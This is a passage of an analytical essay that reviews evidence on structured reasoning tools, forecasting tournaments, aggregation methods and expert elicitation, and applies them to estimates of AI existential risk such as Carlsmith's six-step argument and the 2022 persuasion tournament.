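In 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched a more ambitious programme called CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation). It funded four academic teams to build rival software systems that would combine structured techniques with crowdsourcing, so that analysts in different places could assess evidence and challenge assumptions together.

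Korb, Nyberg and colleagues (2020), in *Individuals vs. BARD*, report that IARPA wanted the programme to improve "quality of reasoning" by d = 0.25 in the first phase, 0.5 in the second and 1.0 in the third. It planned to compare all four systems with individuals using Google's office software, which represented ordinary practice. The volunteers received little or no pay, and IARPA ended its trial early, without useful data, because so many of them dropped out. The results that follow therefore come from the teams that built the systems. Wright (2020), in *Intelligence analysis in multidisciplinary teams*, reports that IARPA took only one project, the University of Melbourne's SWARM, into the second phase, and that there was no third phase.

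People on the SWARM platform work under animal pseudonyms such as "quokka46" so they can criticise each other freely. The platform's main technique is "contending analyses", in which several members of a team each draft an answer to the whole problem, often using different methods. The others comment on the drafts and rate them from 0 to 100, and the team edits the best-rated one into its report. Tim van Gelder, one of the developers, told the government technology magazine GCN (2017) that the main objective was a well-reasoned analysis, "not rational consensus", and that the approach required continuing disagreement.

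In *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020), van Gelder and colleagues compared reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports that analysts wrote using their organisations' normal methods and tools. The platform reports were better reasoned, with an effect size of d = 1.37. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average platform report was better than about 91% of the ordinary ones. This effect size is well above IARPA's target for the third phase, but the comparison does not separate the effects of teamwork, contending analyses and the software itself.

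Wright later tried SWARM in an Australian government workplace and in an analysis competition. SWARM supported most aspects of teamwork, but technical and cultural obstacles hindered its everyday use. Wright concluded that it was more immediately useful for training.

TRACE's developers, who built another of the four systems, tested whether a technique needs a fixed order of steps. In an online experiment, they gave fictional intelligence cases to US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some participants reasoned unaided, some followed a typical structured technique step by step, and some used TRACE, which supports similar kinds of thinking without a set sequence. The TRACE users' reasoning scored higher than that of either other group. Online workers are not analysts, but the result fits the British trial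 of ACH, in which many analysts skipped steps or changed the rules. An assistant that helps with whichever part of a problem a person is working on may do better than one that leads everybody through the same eight steps.

### Teams that build Bayesian networks

The CREATE system with the most fully reported trial is BARD, short for Bayesian ARgumentation via Delphi. Nicholson and Korb (2020), in *BARD*, describe it as a way for groups without special expertise to build Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each circle stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one circle to another means that the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each circle has a table that gives its probability for every combination of the circles pointing to it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is the product of the relevant entries. For a lawn that rain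 or a sprinkler can make wet, the formula is:

P(rain, sprinkler, wet) = P(rain) × P(sprinkler) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler)

Suppose it rains on 20% of nights, the sprinkler runs on 30% of nights regardless of the weather, and the lawn gets wet whenever either happens. The lawn will be wet on 44% of mornings (1 − 0.8 × 0.7). Someone who sees a wet lawn should raise the probability that the sprinkler ran from 30% to 68% (0.30 / 0.44). If they then learn that it rained, they should go back to 30%, because the rain is enough to explain the wet lawn. People find this step, known as "explaining away", hard. Korb and colleagues compare a Bayesian network to a calculator, which combines numbers correctly as long as people enter the ones they believe.

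BARD adds a version of the Delphi method, in which group members exchange anonymous answers and then revise them. At each stage, members work alone before they can see each other's work. The software also drafts text that the team can use in its report to explain how the evidence affects the conclusion.

Korb and colleagues tested the whole system on 256 people, recruited mainly through Monash University in Australia. They randomly assigned 198 to 25 BARD teams and 58 to work alone with Google's software. The people working alone also learned pen-and-paper methods sufficient to solve every problem. Over five weeks, everyone worked on three problems, two of them in two parts. Six markers graded the reports without being told which group had written them. They gave points for correct probabilities and for specific observations that a sound justification should include, such as that one source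 is more reliable than another.

| Problem | Points available | Average, individuals | Average, BARD teams | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smoking and cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| Kernel error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 | 2.2 for both parts |
| Kernel error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 | |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.4 for both parts |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 | |

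The effect size is Glass's Δ, which is like d but divides the difference by the control group's standard deviation alone. The effects are very large, and the trial was randomised and preregistered. About half the participants dropped out, but the rate was similar across conditions, which makes dropout less likely to explain the difference.

A more serious problem is that the study compared BARD teams, which had about five active members, with individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five people working alone will on average score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. A team could therefore show an effect of about 1.2 just by recognising and submitting its best member's unaided report. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups with ordinary software could have beaten BARD on these problems, but they did not test any such groups.

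*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz et al., 2020) provides separate evidence that the networks help. It compared individuals who used BARD without its team features with individuals who had a word processor and general advice on reasoning. The BARD users earned 48% of the available points and the others 32%, an effect size of 0.8. Counting only the answers to the explicit questions raised the effect size to 1.4. BARD therefore made people's answers more accurate, in addition to any effect on how well they explained them.

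Some of the large effect in the team trial may come from a weak control group. Individuals in that trial earned only 17% of the points, compared with 41% for the BARD teams, but members of the control group in the earlier experiment earned 32% by themselves. Korb and colleagues suggest that the earlier participants may have been more able. Those participants also worked in a laboratory for performance bonuses.

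Both experiments used problems ideally suited to Bayesian networks and gave participants every probability they needed. Analysts rarely have this information. BARD can collect and combine people's own estimates, but the trial did not use those features.

### Are better-rated reports more often right?

BARD's markers mostly looked for particular facts and numbers. Graders more often have to judge an argument as a whole, and they disagree a lot. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) asked 15 people with or working towards research degrees in the humanities to score 64 reports from early tests of the SWARM platform. After two hours of joint training, the raters used a scoring guide based on the official standards for US intelligence analysis. The reliability of a single rater's scores was 0.37, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.61 for the average of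 three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15.

Averaging removes random disagreement, but it does not help if all the raters reward the same irrelevant features. These raters complained that the guide encouraged "box-ticking". One felt that it rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", and another said that a report had scored highly without addressing the question. A writer could lose marks for explaining a probability badly, but not for leaving out the explanation. The guide's criterion "makes accurate judgments" does not test whether a judgement is true. It gives no points for an unclear judgement, one for a conditional judgement and two for an unconditional one. This is a poor fit for questions about AI risk, where a careful answer often has to be conditional.

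A platform that supplies headings and a template could raise a report's marks without improving anyone's thinking. BARD's developers checked for this by disguising some of the control group's reports as BARD reports, and some BARD reports as control reports. Across 30 pairs of original and disguised reports, the format had no detectable effect on the marks. This may not hold for other platforms' evaluations, because BARD's markers had an unusually concrete list of things to look for.

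Some of the SWARM researchers tested whether well-rated arguments tend to have correct answers (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023, *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments*). They collected 279 written arguments from teams that had worked on 17 problems with known answers, which included solving logic puzzles, identifying where someone took a photograph and estimating the number of sweets in a jar. Raters saw two arguments about the same problem and chose the better-justified one. When one of the answers was more accurate, 218 online workers chose the argument for it 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Six specialists in logic or the psychology of reasoning, who rated arguments on nine of the problems, did so 74% of the time.

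So rated quality is some guide to accuracy, but how good a guide depends on the problem. The specialists chose the more accurate side 96% of the time on a test of critical reasoning and 92% on syllogisms, but only 65% on a photograph. On a probability problem they did so 44% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In that problem, 20% of Group A and 60% of an equally large Group B have a flying licence, and the teams had to work out the chance that a randomly chosen person without one belongs to Group A. One team wrote out Bayes' theorem in formal notation but used the figures for people with a licence, and answered 25%. Another simply counted the people without licences, found that 80 of the 120 were in Group A, and correctly answered 67%.

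The raters could see the problem, so on the logic questions a specialist could work out the answer and check which team had it right. A reader of a report on AI risk cannot do that, and is more like the raters who had to judge the photograph.

Longer arguments also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.27), so raters have some reason to favour them. The specialists' ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.41), and the online workers' ratings fell in between (0.34). The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from features of the text, such as comparisons with past cases. The model's scores tracked accuracy better than length did on new arguments about familiar problems, but no better than a word count on unfamiliar ones. Anyone who uses an automatic grader to improve an AI assistant's reasoning should test it on subjects it was not trained on,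 because language models can easily produce fluent text.

In a 2009 lecture at the US National Academies, Heuer gave further reasons for judging techniques like ACH by the quality of the analysis rather than by accuracy. He argued that what counts as accurate depends on what people know at the time and on circumstances that later change, and that it is hard to say whether a probability was accurate at all. He was right about single judgements, but researchers can score many of them together, and the correct probability is known in problems like those used to test BARD. Where researchers can measure accuracy, they have little reason to rely on ratings of quality instead.

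For a possible catastrophe decades away, ratings of argument quality may be all we have. A tool that improves those ratings probably helps somewhat, since better-rated arguments are right more often on questions with known answers. But how much the ratings improve is a poor guide to how much accuracy improves. In the British trial, ACH greatly improved analysts' ratings of the clues but did not improve their conclusions.

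### Turning an argument about AI into a probability model

Software may make the reasoning behind a conclusion easier to inspect, even when nobody can check the conclusion itself. AMTAIR is a prototype meant to extract the claims, connections and probabilities from written arguments about AI risk and turn them into Bayesian networks. An earlier project, MTAIR, built such models by hand. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the thesis on AMTAIR, argues that explicit models would let people with different worldviews disagree about premises instead of conclusions.

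AMTAIR's main test case is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Multiplying them gives the overall risk:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The table shows how this 5.1% would change if one of the probabilities were ten percentage points lower or higher. The last probability can rise only to 100%.

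| Claim | Carlsmith's probability | Overall risk if 10 points lower | Overall risk if 10 points higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People can build highly capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| It is much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that people still want to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
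| Some systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power as a result | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| All six changes together | | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Each change makes little difference alone, but together they change the answer by a factor of almost eight. Few people could justify choosing 40% rather than 50% for any of these claims, so the result is compatible with a wide range of views. Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10% in 2022.

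The model helps people find where they disagree. Someone who accepts all of Carlsmith's other numbers but gives the third claim 80% gets an overall risk of about 10%. That person and Carlsmith can then discuss how hard it is to make powerful systems safe, rather than the economic incentives, on which they agree. They can also see that the last claim hardly matters to their dispute, since Carlsmith's estimate would only rise from 5.1% to 5.4% if that claim were certain.

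Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier claims are true. For example, if AI systems turn out to be very hard to make safe, it is more likely that some will seek power in damaging ways. A person who estimates this fourth claim without assuming the earlier ones will give too low a number, which makes the final result too low as well. Adding steps can also make the result too low, because people may not raise their estimates enough to allow for what they have already assumed. Ten steps estimated at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%. The unpacking effect works in the opposite direction, and it made the totals too high in the British trial. The way a tool divides up a question can therefore push its users' estimates up or down.

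Combining several people's answers raises another difficulty, because the result depends on whether the tool averages before or after multiplying. If one expert gives all six claims 90% and another gives them all 30%, their overall risks are 53% and 0.07%, which average to about 27%. But if the tool first averages their answers to each claim, it gets 60% for each, and the product is only about 5%. Both methods look reasonable, and a group that saw only the final number would not know how much it depended on the choice between them.

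The AMTAIR chapter also shows how restating an argument can introduce errors. It cites MTAIR's version of Carlsmith's model and lists the six probabilities as 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65, with a product of about 5%. These are Carlsmith's numbers in a different order, except that one 0.40 has become 0.50, and their product is 6.4%. The first claim also changed, from what will be possible by 2070 to the development of transformative AI this century. An explicit model makes the arithmetic easy to check, but someone still has to compare the claims with the original text.

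In an ordinary Bayesian network, an entry such as 0.40 is a single number, although the chapter describes every parameter as "a distribution, not a point estimate". Showing how unsure people are about that number takes further modelling. The network also covers only the routes to catastrophe that its author included. Carlsmith's argument, for example, concerns AI systems that seek power, so it does not cover people who deliberately use AI to cause a disaster.

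BARD's users did well partly because the problems gave them the right probabilities to enter. But people disagree about the probabilities in Carlsmith's model. Software can calculate that six numbers multiply to 6.4% and not 5%, but multiplying them provides no evidence about whether the third should be 0.4 or 0.8.

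## Which methods have made forecasters more accurate?

The best evidence on how to improve judgement comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events of interest to US intelligence agencies, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned most of them to different kinds of training and teamwork. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) quotes the project's commercial successor as claiming that the median forecast of the project's best people was 35% to 72% more accurate than that of any rival team.

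The project used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, this is double the version that uses only the squared error for the event happening, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. The project scored each forecast daily until the person changed it or the question closed, then averaged the daily scores. It paid volunteers a flat fee for taking part and listed the most accurate on a leaderboard.

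### An hour of training

In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) divided 1,593 people among nine conditions in the tournament's first year. The conditions combined three training options (none, probability or scenario) with three ways of working. Probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training took the same time and taught people to imagine more possible futures, use decision trees and avoid giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

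*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the training. The project merged the two courses into one from the second year.

| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (probability training) | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

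These are good improvements for less than an hour of training. Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones at both the beginning and the end of each season of about nine months. Trainees who returned for another year went into the training group again, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would have lasted longer without a refresher. The table covers only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year, and trained people tended to answer fewer. But Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit in the first two years without that restriction.

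The most useful part of the course may have been the advice on reference classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used to explain a forecast. The 580 explanations that cited reference classes accompanied unusually accurate forecasts, while those that cited other people's perspectives accompanied unusually poor ones. The reference classes may not have caused the accuracy, since people may use them more when a question is easy. Chang and colleagues illustrate the principle with Iraq. In 2003, about 13% of countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as did about 17% of countries in the Middle East. Analysts had specific reasons to suspect Iraq, but they left no record of considering how far those reasons had to move their estimate from such a low starting point.

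### Teams and superforecasters

Forecasters in teams could share news articles, explain their reasoning and criticise each other on a website, but each person still gave a separate probability. The table shows average individual scores in the second year, on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
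| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among untrained people, those in teams had Brier scores 17% lower than those working alone in the first week and 38% lower in the last. In the first year the advantage had grown from 5% to 29%. Team members also learned how to give constructive criticism and keep up standards of evidence, so talking to each other doesn't explain the whole difference. The difference also doesn't show that a team's combined forecast is more accurate than the average forecast of the same number of people working alone, because individuals can improve by moving towards the group's average without making that average more accurate.

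The first superforecasters were the top five performers from each experimental condition in the first year, 60 people in all. The project put them in five teams of 12. If their results had been due to luck, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second year, but they outperformed everyone else by a wide margin. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that the expected decline did not occur in two consecutive years.

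It is harder to say why the superforecasters did so well. They were talented, worked with other talented people, and had a flattering title. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Researchers could not randomly assign people a good record, so an organisation can use the comparison to decide whom to pick, but not to learn how to turn its existing staff into superforecasters.

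A later paper, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), partly separates the effect of selection from that of teamwork. It compares the combined forecasts of elite and ordinary crowds on 136 questions in the fourth year. Some forecasters in each group worked in teams, while others traded individually in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the probability. The elite teams had a Brier score of 0.156, a 23% improvement on the 0.203 of the ordinary teams, which were three times as numerous. In the markets, the elite traders' advantage was 20%. Since these traders did not work in teams, most of the elite advantage probably came from the people themselves. The paper also cites evidence that superforecasters were more accurate than professional analysts with access to classified information.

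### Changing one's mind often

Good forecasters tend to revise their forecasts often and in small steps. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 tournament participants who had not yet become superforecasters. They used how each person updated on half of the questions to predict that person's accuracy on the other half. Their statistical model predicted a Brier score of 0.33 for an untrained person who made 2.8 forecasts per question, and a less accurate 0.39 for one who made 1.1. The size of the revisions mattered about as much. The predicted score was 0.33 for people who typically changed their forecasts by 10 percentage points and 0.39 for those who changed them by 31.

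Small revisions were mainly a sign that the first forecast had been good and needed little correction, so they don't show that people should hold back when they revise. When the researchers recalculated everyone's forecasts with larger or smaller revisions, they found that the actual size was nearly ideal. Making every revision 20% to 30% larger would have improved the final scores by only 0.3%.

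Frequent updating is more likely to have improved accuracy in its own right. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others at first but much more accurate by the end, as one would expect if they kept up with the news. However, the researchers did not assign anyone to update more often, and the frequent updaters also scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness.

### Combining forecasts

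Aggregation combines several people's probabilities into one. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates three ways it can help: by reducing random error, reducing systematic bias or bringing together more information. Simple averaging mainly reduces random error. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, prediction markets were more accurate than the simple average of people's forecasts, but a more elaborate method of combining teams' forecasts was more accurate than the markets. That method's advantage was largest early on in questions that stayed open for a long time.

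The project's method for combining forecasts discarded old ones, gave more weight to people with good records and then adjusted the result. In the fourth year, it used only the most recent 20% of forecasts from ordinary teams and gave the most accurate member about 16 times the weight of a typical one. Choosing good forecasters helped more. A simple average of the elite teams' forecasts had a Brier score 15% lower (better) than the full method applied to ordinary teams. Applying the full method to the elite teams improved their score by roughly another 10%.

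The last adjustment was extremising, which moves an averaged probability away from one half and towards 0 or 1. If p is the average and a is a number greater than 1, the new probability is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With an exponent of 2, an average of 0.70 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The project used smaller exponents of 1.5 for ordinary teams, which turns 0.70 into 0.78, and 1.32 for superforecasters, which turns it into 0.75.

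*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why a combined forecast can rightly be more confident than the people who contributed to it. One reason is that random errors pull the average towards the middle when the right answer is near either end of the scale. If the right answer is 95%, a person can overshoot by at most five points but can undershoot by far more. The other reason is that each person knows only part of the evidence and is suitably cautious about the rest.

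Suppose two people both start at 50% on an event, and independent pieces of evidence lead each of them to 70%. Each piece of evidence has moved the odds from 1:1 to 7:3. Somebody who knew both pieces would multiply the odds and get 49:9, or 84%, which is also the result of extremising 70% with an exponent of 2. But if both people had read the same report, the right answer would still be 70%, and extremising would be wrong because it would count the report twice.

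The formula can also push in the wrong direction when the base rate is far from one half. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of rain in Phoenix, Arizona, which falls on about 10% of days. If two forecasters with separate evidence each say 30%, the formula with an exponent of 2 lowers this to 16%. But both forecasters have found signs that rain is more likely than usual, and each has raised the odds by a factor of about 3.9, from 1:9 to 3:7. Applying that factor twice to the starting odds gives a 62% chance of rain. The paper therefore defines extremising as moving away from the base rate, not from one half. It also shows that when experts share a lot of information, the best forecast can be less extreme than the average.

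Extremising has usually helped in practice. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a related formula on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and the formula beat several common ways of combining forecasts. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, under one standard model of how people's information overlaps, a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than to harm. The same isn't guaranteed for a large push, and the project chose its exponents by checking which ones would have worked in earlier seasons.

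Nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe. Squaring the odds would turn the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers into 0.3%. But it isn't clear whether the figure should go up, go down or stay the same, because the respondents have presumably read many of the same arguments and there is no agreed base rate.

### Delphi, IDEA and devil's advocates

Open discussion lets people share what they know, but the most senior or talkative person may dominate it. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s and BARD later adapted, tries to avoid this by having experts revise anonymous estimates in private. Between rounds, a facilitator sends everyone a summary of the estimates, often with the reasons behind them. After two or more rounds, the facilitator usually takes the median or mean of the final estimates.

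*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Delphi was more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two and about as accurate in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. These counts favour Delphi but don't show how much it helped. Many of the experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, and students are a poor substitute for experts who each know something the others do not.

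In a forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues showed some people the spread of others' forecasts but did not let them talk. These people were more accurate than those who worked entirely alone, and less accurate than those in teams. Among people with probability training, the average scores in the last week of a question were 0.29 alone, 0.23 with others' numbers and 0.19 in a team (lower is better). The teams' extra training may explain some of their lead over people who saw only the numbers, but the result suggests that sharing reasons as well as numbers is useful.

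The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) keeps the private estimates of Delphi but adds open discussion. Participants research a question and give a private first estimate, then see the group's anonymous answers and discuss why they differ. The discussion is meant to uncover missing evidence and make sure everyone understands the question in the same way. Participants don't have to agree. Each then gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages the second estimates.

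Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people in eight groups to estimate 14 future events and conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and second-round estimates were better than first-round ones. However, every group used the protocol, and people may improve simply by thinking again. Testing the effect of discussion would also require groups whose members reconsidered their answers without discussing them.

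The evidence for appointing a devil's advocate is weaker. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) gave business cases to 120 MBA students in groups of four. Judges rated the recommendations of groups that had to formally criticise a proposal more highly than those of groups told to seek consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. The ratings measured the quality of reasoning, since the cases had no later outcome to score the advice against.

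*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared real disagreement with the use of a devil's advocate among 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone initially preferred the same option, while in others one person preferred a different one. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option. An organisation that wants to hear objections may therefore do better to include people who hold them. But this experiment measured how groups searched for information and not their accuracy, so neither trial shows that a devil's advocate makes forecasts better.

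### Why did these methods work when ACH did not?

The successful methods may have worked because they relied on feedback and correction. Tournament forecasters saw their scores and answered many questions whose outcomes were soon known, and statisticians adjusted their probabilities afterwards. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) mostly tells analysts how to think before they reach a judgement.

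The success of training does not fit this explanation well, because training was also instruction given in advance. Scenario training fits especially poorly. Chang and colleagues write that it closely resembled the training intelligence agencies already used, with its emphasis on testing assumptions and imagining alternative futures. In their first-year sample, it improved scores by 11%, about as much as probability training. Mellers and colleagues, who included less active forecasters, found that scenario training was less effective than probability training but still better than no training.

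Chang and colleagues found that at least a year's experience in the tournament, including feedback, did not by itself make forecasters significantly more accurate. In the second year, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both scored 0.39 (lower scores are better). In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, scoring 0.36 compared with the newcomers' 0.33. Scores and rankings may still have encouraged everyone to try harder, but all the groups received them, so we cannot tell from the tournament how people would have done without them.

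Scoring rules can also reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives an example in which a forecaster's score is averaged over the days a question is open. The event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the question's life and no chance after that. If it happens, the question closes and the early forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the early error is averaged with correct forecasts of 0% from the second half. A forecaster who believes 60% therefore gets the best expected score by saying 75% in the first half.

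Correcting judgements after people have made them has better support. Averaging and extremising improved accuracy without requiring anyone to think differently, as did coherentisation in the British trial of ACH. Machine forecasts can also be corrected this way. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a language-model forecasting system that includes a statistical correction for the model's biases. Such corrections usually have to be fitted to past questions with known answers, although coherentisation does not.

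The difference in results may also come from what the methods taught. Probability training taught people to start from a reference class, while ACH has no step for base rates, and most of its users in the British trial ignored them. This would explain why probability training helped on real questions and ACH did not help on a problem where base rates mattered a great deal. It does not explain why scenario training helped, since that put much less emphasis on base rates.

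The tournament was also much more likely to detect a benefit. Relative to the differences between individuals, training had an effect of about d = 0.3 to d = 0.6, depending on the year. Probability training had an effect of 0.46 in the first year. A trial needs about 74 people per group to detect an effect of that size reliably, three times as many as the British trial had. Even so, the British result was in the direction of harm, so the small sample is probably not the only reason that ACH looked worse. Settling the matter would take a tournament in which some forecasters learn ACH and others learn to use base rates.

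### Questions that resolve within a year

Nearly all this evidence concerns the near future. Across the four years of the tournament, the median question stayed open for 82 days, and half stayed open for between 40 and 153 days. The longest in the first two years was open for 418 days. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that forecasters' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. But in the first two years, forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for those made in the last fifth.

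Even superforecasters were less accurate early on, with error scores more than three times as high in the first week of a question as in the last. They were more accurate than other people at both times, which is some reason to trust their longer-range forecasts, but the data only cover forecasts up to about a year ahead. Frequent updating helps because news arrives before the question closes. People can also revise their estimates of whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100, but they won't see the outcome in time to learn whether the revisions were improvements.

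Rare events can make a single question a poor test of a forecasting method. One question in the first year asked whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at the base rate of about 20% and sensibly lowered their estimates as the months passed quietly. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on the question (1.44) than untrained people working alone (1.31). Such surprises did little to hide the benefits of training and teamwork over 199 questions. A forecast of human extinction concerns a single question, so surprises cannot be averaged out, and nobody could score the forecast if extinction happened.

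## What has structured discussion done to expert disagreement about AI risk?

Since 2022, researchers have tried several of these methods on AI risk itself. They have offered prizes for persuasive arguments, paired sceptics with worried experts on video calls, and collected rounds of anonymous estimates from a large panel. In the two exercises that followed opposing groups over time, the groups' views hardly converged, but the researchers learned a good deal about why the groups disagreed.

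### A tournament about human extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Over four stages, they made forecasts and then refined them, along with their written reasons, in teams. Prizes for good explanations gave them a reason to share their best arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

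| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the population to below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimates of AI risk by 2100 are six to eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

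The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational people begin with identical probabilities and their current beliefs are common knowledge, those beliefs must be the same. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is especially doubtful in practice. People who start from different probabilities can both reason well and still disagree.

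Karger and colleagues suspect a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events would not soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The forecasts are weak evidence of this bias, though, because someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI to be decades away would have made the same ones.

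Different expectations about when powerful AI will arrive explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or would transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median fell from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. For extinction by 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, so in relative terms the longer period narrowed the gap more than the shared assumption about AI progress did.

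The two groups also agreed more about what to do than about the probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both groups gave the largest share to AI risk.

### Paying people to predict each other

Nobody could check in 2022 whether a forecast about 2100 was right, so for questions about years after 2030, the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will say. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and of the superforecasters. Their scores depended on how close those predictions came. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might encourage accuracy. If each team expects the others to aim for the truth, its best way to match them is to do the same. In a randomised experiment,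 the method's inventors found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those produced by ordinary Brier scoring.

This reasoning is weaker when everyone knows that opinion is divided. Suppose an expert believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the superforecasters' median to be 0.4%. The expert will score best by predicting 0.4%, whatever the true risk is. A good score shows that the expert understands the superforecasters, which is a different skill from judging how dangerous AI is.

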